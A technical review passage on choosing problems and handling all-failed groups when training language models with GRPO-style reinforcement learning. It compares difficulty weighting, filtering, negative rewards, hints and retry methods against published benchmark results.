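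Sampling gives a steadier update for the same number of attempts. Weighting uses 400 groups on the easy problem in the example, then shrinks their effect to almost nothing. If every group's update is about equally noisy, which is roughly true of GRPO with large groups, weighting needs about 1,650 groups to match the precision that sampling gets from 1,200. The difference is clearest on very hard problems. At a pass rate of 1%, a group of eight attempts has an 8% chance of being mixed. Multiplying the group's advantages by seven doesn't change that chance, whereas sampling seven groups gives a 43% chance of getting at least one mixed group.

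Sampling by failure rate wastes more attempts on unsolvable problems than weighting does. Suppose 20 of 100 problems have a pass rate of zero, 40 have a pass rate of 1/2 and 40 have a pass rate of 7/8. Uniform sampling uses 20% of attempts on the unsolvable problems and sampling by failure rate uses 44%, though these groups provide no learning signal in GRPO. Sampling by failure rate also has to estimate pass rates from earlier results, whereas a weight can be calculated from the current group.

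Heckel and colleagues tested only the weighting that is equivalent to Kimi's sampling rule, so their results don't show how much the steadier updates from sampling would help.

### Filling the batch with mixed groups

DAPO samples several attempts at each problem, discards problems whose attempts are all correct or all wrong, and continues until it has a full batch. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), it samples 512 problems at a time from a set of 17,000 mathematics problems, with 16 attempts at each, for a total of 8,192 attempts. If half the problems are discarded, filling a batch takes about twice as many attempts as it contains.

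Harder problems take more attempts to produce a usable group, meaning one with both correct and incorrect answers. With groups of 16, this takes about 20 attempts on average for a problem with a 10% pass rate, 108 at 1% and 1,000 at 0.1%. DAPO moves on to other problems when every attempt in a group fails, rather than retrying the same problem until it gets a usable group, so very hard problems rarely enter the batch.

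DAPO's rule makes each update larger and less noisy by putting more mixed groups, those with both right and wrong answers, in the batch. It doesn't shift emphasis toward hard problems. Plain GRPO already learns nothing from groups that aren't mixed, so removing them leaves each problem's share of the average update unchanged.

Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of filter on its own in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*. They started with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that had learned from 1,100 worked solutions, mostly to competition-style problems, and trained it with 16 attempts at each of 16 problems per step. Keeping only problems with both correct and incorrect attempts raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 26.3 to 27.3. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the complete DAPO method beat GRPO on two of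 three models, but DAPO differs from GRPO in more than this filter.

### Keeping only a band of pass rates

Bae and colleagues then narrowed the range of pass rates they kept. Their program generates attempts at many problems in parallel, keeps a problem only if its pass rate falls within the chosen range, and stops once 16 problems qualify. The average score was 28.4 with a range of 0.1 to 0.9, 29.8 with 0.2 to 0.8, 30.1 with 0.3 to 0.7 and 29.9 with 0.4 to 0.6. They also report a gain of up to 10 points on the AIME, but the contest has only 30 problems, so 10 points is a difference of three problems.

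A narrow band takes more compute because many suitable problems fall outside it by chance. If the true pass rate is one half, the success rate in 16 attempts lies between 0.3 and 0.7 in 92% of groups, but between 0.4 and 0.6 in only 55%. Bae and colleagues found that the narrowest band could increase total training time. In the best case, filtering exceeded plain GRPO's highest validation reward within 60% of the training time.

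Filters that removed only easy problems or only hard ones did worse than plain GRPO, averaging 25.9 or less. This doesn't show that medium problems are better than hard ones, because the filters that removed only easy problems kept the groups in which every attempt failed. Another filter removed only those groups, which shouldn't hurt, but it also scored lower than plain GRPO. The groups may have had some effect because training also rewarded format and language, but differences of about a point could also be due to chance.

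Bae and colleagues' theoretical argument for pass rates near one half is weak. They consider how far the best model that the KL penalty allows is from the starting model, and claim that on a given problem this distance is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), where β is the strength of the penalty. This formula is highest at p = 1/2, but it comes from an approximation that is accurate only when β is large. The exact distance is

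$$\log\left(1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}\right)-\frac{p}{\beta}$$

With β = 0.1, it is 6.7 at a pass rate of 10% and 4.3 at 50%, although the claimed minimum at 50% is 12.5. By this measure, the model has more to gain from the harder problem. The remaining reasons to choose medium problems are the experimental results and that these problems produce mixed groups more reliably.

### Training on the hardest tenth

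Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) argue in *Hard Examples Are All You Need* that developers who can train on only a tenth of their problems should pick the hardest tenth. They used two tasks. One is GSM8K, which has 7,473 grade-school word problems for training. In the other, from the BIG-Bench Hard collection, the model must track seven objects through a series of swaps. This task has 125 problems for training and 125 for testing.

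Before training, each model made five attempts at every GSM8K problem and ten at every swap problem. Pikus and colleagues then selected the tenth with the lowest success rates, the tenth with the highest, the tenth closest to the median, or a random tenth. Every run had the same budget of 1,000 updates, each from one group of eight attempts at one problem. The table shows how many percentage points each model gained on the test problems:

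| Task and model | Easiest | Medium | Hardest | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 34.2 | 29.5 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| GSM8K, Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 37.3 | 36.2 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 |
| Swaps, Qwen3-4B | 0.8 | −3.2 | 13.6 | −1.6 |
| Swaps, Qwen3-14B | 3.2 | 10.1 | 22.4 | 12.5 |
| Swaps, Phi-4 | 29.6 | 28.8 | 32.8 | 28.8 |

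The paper's abstract claims gains of up to 47% from training on the hardest tenth of problems, compared with 3 to 15% from the easiest tenth. Ye's summary gives the 47 in percentage points, but the largest gain in the paper's tables is 40.3 points. The range of 3 to 15 leaves out three of the seven rows, including Llama's, where the easiest tenth gave a gain of 36.5 points.

The hardest tenth did best in every row, but a random tenth was often close. On GSM8K, random selection achieved 86% to 98% of the gain. The gap was wider for the two Qwen models on the swap task, but a tenth of that task's training set is only 12 problems.

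Pikus and colleagues attribute the advantage to mixed groups. When Qwen3-4B trained on the hardest tenth of GSM8K, 34% of its groups were mixed, compared with under 4% when it trained on the easiest tenth. Both runs used the same number of attempts, but the run on the hardest tenth had about nine times as many groups to learn from. Across models and selections, a larger share of mixed groups was associated with a larger gain. But mixed groups can't be the whole explanation, because for each of the three main models on GSM8K, the medium tenth produced more mixed groups than the random tenth but a smaller gain.

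In another experiment, Pikus and colleagues separated problems with a pass rate below 25% from the rest. On GSM8K, Phi-4, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B reached 92%, 84% and 86% after training on the harder problems, compared with 78%, 68% and 71% after training on the same number of easier problems, and 85%, 77% and 85% after training on both kinds together. This supports dropping easy problems more than it supports choosing only the hardest tenth.

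They also tested the four GSM8K versions of Qwen3-4B on the first part of the 2025 AIME. The pass@8 score was 40.0% after training on the hardest tenth, 26.7% after the medium tenth, and 33.3% for the other two versions and the untrained model. The contest has only 15 questions, so the version trained on the hardest tenth beat the untrained model by one question. That lead is too small to support the paper's claim that training on hard problems generalizes better.

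The method saves training time but not the cost of labeling answers, although Pikus and colleagues give lower labeling costs as the main reason for using it. They measure difficulty by checking the model's attempts, which requires an answer to every problem in the full set.

### Whether the hardest problems were solvable

Problems in the hardest tenth of GSM8K were usually not impossible for these models. Of the groups sampled from these problems, 30% to 40% were mixed (containing both correct and incorrect answers) for the three main models, and 55% were mixed for Llama. Five attempts are too few to separate difficult problems from impossible ones. A problem with a 20% pass rate fails five times in a row 33% of the time, yet 83% of its groups of eight are mixed.

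Some of the initial failures may not have been failures of reasoning. A gain of 40.3 points means Llama started at or below 59.7% on GSM8K, but Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *D2Evo*, measured 83.7% for the same model before any training. The gap could come from differences in prompts, length limits or answer formats, or from the compressed 4-bit models that Pikus and colleagues used. If many attempts failed for such reasons, failures on the hardest problems would have been easier to fix than the pass rates suggest.

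On harder mathematics, selecting problems the model never solved did much worse. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports results for three models trained on parts of MATH, a set of competition problems, according to how the untrained model did in eight attempts. These are average scores on five benchmarks:

| Training problems | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct |
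|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 30.9 | 36.1 | 21.3 |
| All | 37.6 | 46.7 | 20.8 |
| Solved at least once, not always | 38.1 | 47.6 | 21.3 |
| Never solved | 31.9 | 35.5 | 19.7 |

Training on problems a model had never solved left two of the three models below their untrained scores. Training on medium-difficulty problems beat training on everything, but by less than a point in each case. For DeepSeek-Math, none of the selections improved on the untrained model.

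The results in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (Li, Chen and Lu, 2026) suggest a more precise limit. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, using only problems whose current success rate fell within a chosen band. Training only on problems with three to five correct attempts out of eight gave a test accuracy of 64.5%, about the same as plain GRPO's 64.4%. Starting with easier problems and moving in stages to those with two to four correct attempts gave 65.9%. After another 100 updates on problems with one to three correct attempts, accuracy fell to 64.1%.

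The same pattern appeared in all three repetitions, but the differences were small. Li and colleagues also chose the 65.9% version because it did best on a separate set of problems, so some later decline was likely no matter what the model trained on next. Still, the result fits Decugis and colleagues' finding that weights work best when they peak at a pass rate between 0.3 and 0.5.

*CircuitLens* (2026) warns that training on problems of intermediate difficulty can lead to worse performance on the hardest test problems than training on a random selection. Its experiments cover only Qwen2.5-Math models.

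Pikus and colleagues' title is therefore too broad. Their results support dropping problems that the model nearly always solves. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) also cites work on a counting task in which training on problems of mixed difficulty was up to five times as sample-efficient as training on easy ones. But the hardest problems in a set are useful only if the model sometimes solves them. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) cites Pikus and colleagues as part of its reason for training on the 5,399 problems in a collection of advanced mathematics that are rated at least 8.5 out of 10 for difficulty. Such a rating doesn't show whether a particular model can solve a problem.

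*Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) keeps problems that a comparable or slightly weaker model rarely solves, then removes those that the model being trained solves too rarely or too often. This requires an extra round of attempts by each model, and the estimated solve rates go out of date once training begins.

### Writing new problems of medium difficulty

A model that improves can run out of medium problems. Zhang and colleagues' method, D2Evo, trains the model to write new ones as well as solve them. Each of its three rounds works as follows:

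1. The model attempts every problem in a set of about 7,000, 32 times each, and the program keeps those in a medium band as examples.
2. The model learns to write new problems based on these examples. A new problem earns the full reward if the model's success rate on it falls within the target band, and less the further it falls outside.
3. The model trains on the examples together with the new problems that fall within the band.

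Zhang and colleagues set the band at 0.4 to 0.8. They apply these limits to difficulty in one place and to the success rate in another, so the band could mean success rates of 20% to 60% or of 40% to 80%.

Dai and colleagues' reworded questions keep their original answers, but D2Evo's new problems come without answers, so D2Evo treats the most common answer among the model's own attempts as correct. If 13 of 32 attempts agree on the same wrong answer and the rest are scattered, the problem appears to have a 41% success rate and can be classified as medium difficulty. When Zhang and colleagues checked problems from the final round with GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, the most common answer matched GPT-5.2's only about three quarters of the time.

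The table gives average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.9 | 47.2 | 29.4 |
| GRPO on 19,000 problems | 49.3 | 52.7 | 31.1 |
| D2Evo | 51.4 | 55.3 | 33.1 |

D2Evo used fewer than 2,000 existing problems to train each model, but it needed far more computing time than one would expect from so few problems. Measuring the difficulty of 7,000 problems takes 224,000 attempts in each round, before any training.

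When trained on selected medium problems without learning to write new ones, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 47.9 and the 8-billion-parameter model scored 51.4. Both scored lower than when trained on all 19,000 problems. D2Evo's advantage over ordinary training therefore depends on writing new problems, since selection alone left too few to match the results of training on the full set.

### Outdated estimates and forgotten problems

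Li and colleagues measured how quickly difficulty estimates go out of date. They tracked 1,495 GSM8K problems through an ordinary GRPO run, using 32 attempts per problem for each measurement. The average success rate rose from 66% to 80%. Of the 270 problems that started with success rates between 37.5% and 62.5%, only 56 ended in that range. The ranking from easy to hard changed much less, with a correlation of 0.81 between start and finish. An old estimate can therefore still show which of two problems is harder, but not which problems are now of medium difficulty.

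Training can still work when the estimates are outdated. In another experiment, Li and colleagues ordered all the problems from easy to hard before training and never updated the order. Late in the run, the next 500 problems had an expected success rate of 40% but an actual rate of 56%. The model still reached 65.2%, more than it did with the medium band that Li and colleagues kept up to date.

A model that practices only hard problems may also get worse at easy ones. Li and colleagues report that success rates changed direction at least once on 53% of the tracked problems, counting only changes of 12.5 percentage points or more. Much of this may be noise rather than forgetting. For a problem the model solves half the time, 12.5 points is the standard deviation of the difference between two estimates from 32 attempts each. When they counted only changes of 25 points or more, the share fell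 to 5%.

There is stronger evidence that training on unsuitable problems can harm a model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* describes ten runs that each trained a model on a single problem it had failed eight times. The model scored 64.0% on MATH-500, a standard test set, before training and between 48.0% and 71.4% after these runs. Pikus and colleagues found no such overall loss on GSM8K. Training on the hardest tenth of its problems raised accuracy on a test that also includes easy ones.

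Sampling problems strictly in proportion to their failure rate can hide forgetting. If the model solves a problem on all eight attempts, the estimated failure rate is zero, so the program never samples that problem again and can't detect a later decline. A problem with a true pass rate of 90% has a 43% chance of passing all eight attempts. Giving every problem a small minimum chance of selection prevents this, but it uses some attempts on problems the model has already mastered.

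## Problems that every attempt fails

Weighting and selection help only if the model sometimes gets a problem right. When every attempt at a problem fails, GRPO gives each one an advantage of zero. A weight multiplies that advantage, so it stays at zero however large the weight is. A larger reward for correct answers doesn't help either, because no attempt earns it. Training has to either get a signal from the failures or change the attempts so that some succeed.

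### How often a whole group fails

If a problem has pass rate p, the probability that all N attempts at it fail is (1 − p)^N:

| Pass rate | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% | almost never |
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 94% | 77% |

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success, and about 3,000 if it solves the problem 0.1% of the time.

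If the goal is a higher average pass rate, GRPO loses little by ignoring groups in which every attempt fails. Suppose a problem's pass rate were known to be 1%, and the training program subtracted 0.01 from each reward instead of the group mean. A success would get an advantage of +0.99 and a failure −0.01, so eight failures together would count for less than a tenth as much as one success. Nearly all the useful signal would come from successes, which these groups don't yet contain. Penalizing failures more heavily than this assumes that they contain other useful information.

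### Training only on wrong answers

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested how much a model can learn from failures alone. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, with eight attempts at each, and used only the wrong attempts in the updates. The model was about as accurate at pass@1 as models trained with PPO and GRPO, and more accurate at pass@256. Training only on correct attempts also raised pass@1, but made the model worse than the original beyond pass@8.

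Training Qwen3-4B on wrong answers with its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length, switched off brought its pass@1 on MATH to 94.0%, compared with 93.9% for GRPO. The untrained model scored 94.5% in thinking mode, so the training mostly brought out an ability it already had.

This fits how a penalty works. A language model's probabilities for the next token must add up to one, so when training lowers one of them, others rise. Zhu, Xia and colleagues show that the increase goes mainly to the tokens the model already favors. Suppose four tokens are possible, only one of them leads to the answer, and training penalizes the likeliest wrong one. After a fairly large step, the probabilities might change like this:

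| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, sampled and penalized | 60% | 41% |
| Wrong, second choice | 30% | 47% |
| Wrong, third choice | 9.9% | 12% |
| Correct | 0.1% | 0.11% |

The penalty would have helped a great deal if the second choice had been correct, but here it mostly replaces one mistake with another. Penalizing wrong answers can therefore teach a model to choose among approaches it is already likely to try, but it does almost nothing to guide the model toward one it hardly ever tries. When every attempt at a problem fails, the correct approach is often one the model hardly ever tries. The experiments don't test this case separately, because they also used wrong attempts from groups that contained correct ones.

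Penalizing a failed attempt also penalizes its correct steps, which can be useful for training. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on 19,000 solutions that all ended in a wrong answer. The model beat Qwen's instruction-tuned version by 31.67 points on the 2024 AIME, and scored only 5 to 10 points lower across benchmarks than a model trained on correct solutions. Part of the gain may come from copying the style of long reasoning, since the solutions came from a dataset built with DeepSeek-R1. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites work in which a model learned much more from near misses than from random wrong answers.

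### When penalties do harm

Zhu, Xia and colleagues recommend a method called Weighted-REINFORCE, which reinforces correct answers but gives more weight to penalizing wrong ones. They report that it improved pass@k on three mathematics benchmarks. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) got much worse results in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, where they used it to train the same 7-billion-parameter model on problems where fewer than 20% of the model's initial attempts succeeded. On the 2024 AIME, Weighted-REINFORCE's pass@1 was 15.2%, compared with 28.3% for GRPO, and its pass@256 was 56.7%, compared with 73.3% for the untrained model.

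The difficulty of the training problems may explain the conflict. Zhu, Liu and colleagues gave each correct attempt half the weight of a wrong one. If 70% of attempts are correct, the rewards for correct attempts have a total weight of 0.35 and the penalties for wrong ones have a total weight of 0.30. If only 20% are correct, the totals are 0.10 and 0.80, so most of the update consists of penalties.

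Even a small penalty can do harm when it applies only to all-failed groups. Zhu, Liu and colleagues gave every attempt in such groups an advantage of −0.1 and otherwise trained with GRPO. Their results, reported as differences from their own method, imply a pass@1 of about 10% on the 2024 AIME and 2% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 28.3% and 13.5% for GRPO, which ignores all-failed groups. With a penalty of −1, the implied pass@256 on the 2024 AIME is about 50%, again below the untrained model. Each result comes from a single training run, but the losses are large. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* also cites earlier work in which penalizing every wrong output made training unstable.

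Virtual rewards are another way to produce a penalty. The training program calculates the advantages as if the group contained a reward that no attempt earned. For example, adding one imaginary success to eight failures raises the mean to 1/9 and gives each failure an advantage of −0.35, close to the −0.38 that wrong attempts get in a real group with one success in eight. Zhu, Liu and colleagues mention NGRPO, a method of this type by Nan and colleagues, and criticize such methods for putting roughly equal pressure on all failures. They did not test NGRPO, so their results with fixed penalties are only indirect evidence about it.

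Penalizing failed attempts isn't always harmful when every attempt at a problem fails. Plateau-R, a weighting from Heckel and colleagues, did worse on number puzzles when it ignored such problems. The puzzles have short answers, so ruling out common mistakes may have left the model with better options.

### Using entropy to tell failures apart

If equal penalties are the problem, a training program needs another way to distinguish failures that have the same reward. It could use their length or how uncertain the model was while writing them. RL-ZVP, a method by Le and colleagues, uses uncertainty. In groups that are all correct or all wrong, it sets the size of each token's advantage by the model's entropy at that point, so tokens where the model was unsure count more.

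RL-ZVP's gains were small in an independent test. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) reports results for two Qwen3.5 models, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, on text, image and video tasks. Adding RL-ZVP to a version of GRPO that revisits earlier problems raised the six average scores by 0.1 to 0.3 points.

*Beyond Entropy* (2026) argues that entropy is the wrong signal because it measures only uncertainty, which can be high both when a model is about to find the right idea and when it is confused. In a test that trained only on groups with zero advantages, RL-ZVP averaged 61.3 on seven benchmarks. The paper's own method, which uses a contrastive measure intended to track whether each token is correct, did 3.2% better on average. The test included groups in which every attempt succeeded, so it doesn't show how much a model learns from failures alone under either method.

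Researchers also disagree about which failures to penalize most. The LENS method penalizes a wrong answer more when the model was confident in it. Zhu, Liu and colleagues do nearly the opposite, based on their study of what happens before a model first solves a problem.

### From unsolved to solved

Zhu, Liu and colleagues track how many training steps it takes for a problem to get its first correct attempt, and how many problems go from no correct attempts at one check to at least one at the next.

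They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for ten steps on the same 1,024 problems, with eight attempts at each problem per step. They then returned to the point where the most problems were becoming solved and continued training from there twice, changing only the randomness of sampling. To see which problems had changed, they sampled 64 attempts per problem.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues call the first version the good one. In that version, 120 training problems went from unsolved to solved and 116 went from solved to unsolved, a net gain of 4. The second version gained 118 and lost 103, a net gain of 15. On three sets of test problems, though, the first version gained more problems than the second and lost no more.

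Many of these changes may be due to luck. If a model's pass rate on a problem stays at 1%, it has a 47% chance of solving the problem at least once in 64 attempts. The problem would therefore appear to go from unsolved to solved between two checks about a quarter of the time, even though the model had learned nothing. A gradual rise in the pass rate can also cause an abrupt jump in these counts.

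To find out what precedes a first success, the researchers compared failed attempts at problems that the model later solved with failed attempts at problems it didn't. On problems it later solved, its entropy was higher near the start of its attempts. They measure this with a ratio. If H_t is the entropy at token t, then exp(H_t) is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing among, and the ratio is

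$$d = \frac{\text{average of } e^{H_t} \text{ over the first 20\% of tokens}}{\text{average of } e^{H_t} \text{ over all tokens}}$$

If the model effectively chooses among 1.8 tokens early on and 1.2 over the whole attempt, d is 1.5. A high d could mean that the model is still considering several approaches, while a low d could mean that it has settled on one that doesn't work.

The signal is real but weak, at least for programming. In a similar experiment with Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 512 programming problems, a related ratio averaged 1.10 for problems the model solved at the next step and 1.07 for those it didn't. Given one problem of each kind, choosing the one with the higher ratio would identify the solved problem about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

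### NAPO

Negative-Augmented Policy Optimization (NAPO) turns this ratio into a penalty. It uses ordinary GRPO for groups with at least one success. In an all-failed group, it rescales the ratios so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then sets each attempt's advantage to the negative of its rescaled ratio. If four failed attempts have ratios of 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, their advantages are 0, −0.2, −0.6 and −1.

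The attempts that seem closest to success therefore get the largest penalties. Zhu, Liu and colleagues justify this by how easily a penalty can change each attempt. A penalty has little effect on a token the model writes with near certainty, because the gradient for that token is close to zero. But when the model is choosing among several tokens, a penalty can move it to another approach.

The evidence doesn't fully support this design, because the study compared attempts at different problems but NAPO compares attempts at the same problem. The study counted all attempts at a problem as promising if the model later solved it. The rescaling removes differences between problems, so even a hopeless problem usually has one attempt with a penalty of −1.

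Zhu, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with eight attempts per problem and tested it on two AIME contests, on AMC23 (another contest), and on Math-Beyond, a benchmark of problems that are hard for base models. Each cell gives pass@1 and then pass@256:

| Training | AMC23 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Math-Beyond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 / 100 | 8.6 / 73.3 | 3.1 / 40.0 | 4.3 / 39.8 |
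| GRPO | 73.5 / 97.5 | 28.3 / 70.0 | 13.5 / 46.7 | 13.4 / 33.7 |
| NAPO | 71.4 / 97.5 | 29.9 / 80.0 | 12.2 / 53.3 | 13.5 / 35.9 |

Measured by pass@256, NAPO solved three more problems than GRPO on one AIME contest and two more on the other. Pass@1 rose slightly on two of the benchmarks and fell on the other two. On Math-Beyond, NAPO's pass@256 was still below the untrained model's. NAPO did solve more test problems in the first 50 steps, and its extra calculations took only about 0.03% of each step's time.

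With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, NAPO raised pass@256 on the 2024 AIME from 33.3 to 37.8 but lowered it on the 2025 contest from 20.0 to 13.3. The researchers hadn't adjusted the method for that model. Their strongest result is that NAPO beat equal penalties by a wide margin, which shows that grading the penalties avoids most of the damage equal penalties cause. NAPO's advantage over ignoring all-failed groups is much less certain.

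### More attempts, and more varied ones

Extra attempts are the most direct remedy, since they produce successes for GRPO to reinforce. Far fewer are needed if the training program adds them only to problems where the first attempts all fail. Suppose 80 of 100 problems have a pass rate of 50% and the other 20 have a pass rate of 1%. Making 64 attempts at every problem takes 6,400 attempts. Making eight at each, and 56 more only if all eight fail, takes about 1,850. Either way, nine or ten of the hard problems get at least one success. A single success among 64 attempts gets an advantage of √63 ≈ 7.9, while each failure gets −0.13.

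Training with more attempts per problem doesn't always produce a better model. In *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct using GRPO. Average pass@1 on five mathematics benchmarks was 45.4% with 8 attempts per problem, 47.0% with 16 and 48.7% with 32, but fell to 45.1% with 64. They attribute the drop to instability. The run with 64 attempts per problem generated about eight times as many tokens as the run with 8.

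Repeated attempts are often similar, so varying them can help without increasing their number. *Beyond Policy Rollouts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes EDEN, a method that changes the input for 4 of every 16 attempts. It adds one position after the problem and fills it with the numerical representation of an ordinary token plus random noise. The four attempts share the same token but get different noise, so they differ from the normal attempts and from one another.

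Training with EDEN produced more mixed groups from the same number of attempts. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, average pass@8 on six benchmarks rose from 70.9 with GRPO to 74.0, and for the 7-billion-parameter version it rose from 74.4 to 78.0. Pass@1 rose by 2.4 points for the smaller model and 0.6 points for the larger one. Raising the sampling temperature alone did not improve the smaller model's pass@8. But if all 16 attempts at a problem fail, their advantages are still zero.

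### Starting from part of a solution

Giving the model help, such as the first steps of a solution, can make successes common enough to learn from. Suppose a solution has four steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time. Without help, its pass rate is 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.8%, and a group of eight attempts contains a success only 6% of the time. If the model is given the first two steps, its pass rate rises to 9% and the chance that the group contains a success rises to 53%. With three steps given, the pass rate is 30% and the chance of a success is 94%.

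But training with hints doesn't match how the model is used. Training on a problem x with a hint h raises π(y | x, h), the probability of a good attempt y given both. Users supply only x, and π(y | x) isn't guaranteed to rise as well, so the model may learn to finish solutions without learning to start them.

Wang, Ming and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, deal with this by varying how much help the model gets. They first trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 40,000 problems and collected about 6,500 that it failed in all 20 attempts. GPT-4.1 and human reviewers removed flawed items, leaving 5,700. The researchers then divided a reference solution to each problem into four parts and made several training examples from it, supplying anywhere from none to all four parts. Examples with all four parts leave the model little to do except state the answer, while those with none keep it practicing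 the task it will face later.

They compared this with two other ways of continuing the training:

| Training | AIME 2024 | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 46.7 | 65.0 |
| Then hard problems without help | 41.7 | 63.6 |
| Then easy and hard problems mixed | 40.0 | 63.1 |
| Then hard problems with partial solutions | 50.4 | 67.0 |

Further training on the same hard problems raised the average score by 2.0 points with partial solutions and lowered it without them. Training with partial solutions also used more examples per problem, so the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. The gain on the 2024 AIME was about one more problem solved.

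Wang and colleagues chose the amount of help in advance. Other methods adapt it to the model. One, R³, starts the model near the end of a known solution and moves the starting point back toward the beginning, so the model has to write more and more of the solution itself. Lee and colleagues describe several methods that use reference solutions only when all of the model's attempts fail. This avoids helping with problems the model can already solve, but it still requires solutions to the hardest ones.

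### Rewarding each step of an expert's solution

*Supervised Reinforcement Learning* describes a method, SRL, that doesn't require the model to reach a correct answer at all. It works as follows:

1. A stronger model writes a solution in numbered steps.
2. The training program makes a separate exercise for each step except the last. The exercise contains the problem and all the earlier steps.
3. The model reasons in its own words and then writes the next step.
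4. The reward is the similarity between its step and the expert's, or −1 if the format is wrong.

The reward is the similarity between the model's step and the expert's step, 2M/T, where M is the amount of matching text and T is the combined length of the two steps. For example, steps of 40 and 60 characters with 30 matching characters score 0.6. Because most attempts get slightly different scores, GRPO can compare them even when none would lead to the right answer. The reward ignores the model's private reasoning, so the model can reach the expert's step in its own way.

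The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 difficult problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1, and tested it on four mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6 |
| Imitating R1's full reasoning | 16.6 |
| GRPO with a checker | 24.5 |
| SRL | 27.6 |
| SRL, then GRPO with a checker | 28.3 |

Copying the expert directly made the model much worse, so reference solutions aren't enough by themselves. Rewarding the model for how closely its whole solution matched the expert's gave 25.9, which suggests that dividing the solution into steps helps. SRL also depends on discarding groups whose rewards are nearly equal. Without that filter, it scored 24.7, almost the same as the untrained model.

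SRL exercises give the model the expert's earlier steps, which it won't have when it solves problems on its own. Only the exercise for the first step starts from the problem alone. Following SRL with ordinary GRPO addresses this, because the model then has to solve whole problems unaided. SRL's reward also measures how closely a step resembles the expert's, not whether it is correct. A valid step that differs from the expert's gets a low score, while a wrong step that copies most of the expert's wording can get a high one.

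SRL also worked for software repair, where each step is a command. The researchers made 134,000 exercises from 5,000 recorded sessions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixing code. Training on these exercises raised the share of problems a 7-billion-parameter coding model resolved in a standard test from 3.2% to 8.6%. A model trained by imitation from the same starting point resolved 4.2%.

### Suggesting a strategy

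A hint can also be only a few words long. Lee and colleagues' method, NudgeRL, adds the name of a technique, such as "Pythagorean theorem", to the problem. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, suggests two techniques for each problem without having to solve it, and nobody checks its suggestions. Each attempt gets one of them only half the time, so the model being trained also practices without help.

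NudgeRL has a second way to handle the mismatch. After the model writes attempt y with a suggestion, an extra term in the loss trains it to write the same attempt without one:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[A(y)\,\log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here x is the original problem. If the attempt succeeded and has a positive advantage, the model becomes more likely to use that approach when nobody suggests it. EDEN similarly removes the added noise from the input before it calculates the update. Both methods reinforce attempts that the model might rarely have written from the original problem alone, and EDEN limits this effect by reducing the advantages of those attempts.

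With groups of 8 attempts, NudgeRL reached an average pass@1 of 48.9%, compared with 45.4% for GRPO with groups of 8 and 48.7% for GRPO with groups of 32. It used about a third as much computing as the GRPO run with 32, even though its extra loss term adds 44% to the computing needed for training. Randomly chosen techniques worked better than those ranked as most suitable, so the benefit seems to come more from trying different approaches than from how suitable they are. NudgeRL is therefore most promising for problems the model fails because it keeps repeating one approach, and less promising for problems it can't solve with any approach.

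### Asking the model to try again

*A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the model the least informative help of all. When the model answers wrongly, the program adds a message such as "Try again", and the model answers again with its earlier answers in its context. The method, Unary Feedback as Observation (UFO), usually allows five turns.

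Ordinary training makes models repeat themselves. In about 70% of the cases where such a model failed five times in a row, it had given the same answer each time. UFO's reward therefore has two parts. A correct answer earns 0.5^n on turn n, or 0.5 on the first turn and 0.125 on the third. The program then subtracts a penalty that grows with the share of repeated answers. The declining reward reduced the average number of turns by about 10% compared with a constant reward, without lowering the success rate.

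For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, success within five turns on competition-style mathematics rose from 79.7% with single-turn training to 88.5% with UFO. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it rose from 66.8% to 85.2%. MMLU questions have only four options, so a model that never repeated an answer would always succeed by the fourth turn. Some of the MMLU gain probably comes from avoiding repetition rather than better reasoning.

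UFO's "try again" message can also be available after training, because a user can say it. But a user who doesn't know the answer can't tell when to say it. The researchers report that UFO also improved success on the first turn, and that it still helped when they used the message in training but not in the test, so the model had learned something that doesn't depend on the message.

### What each remedy requires

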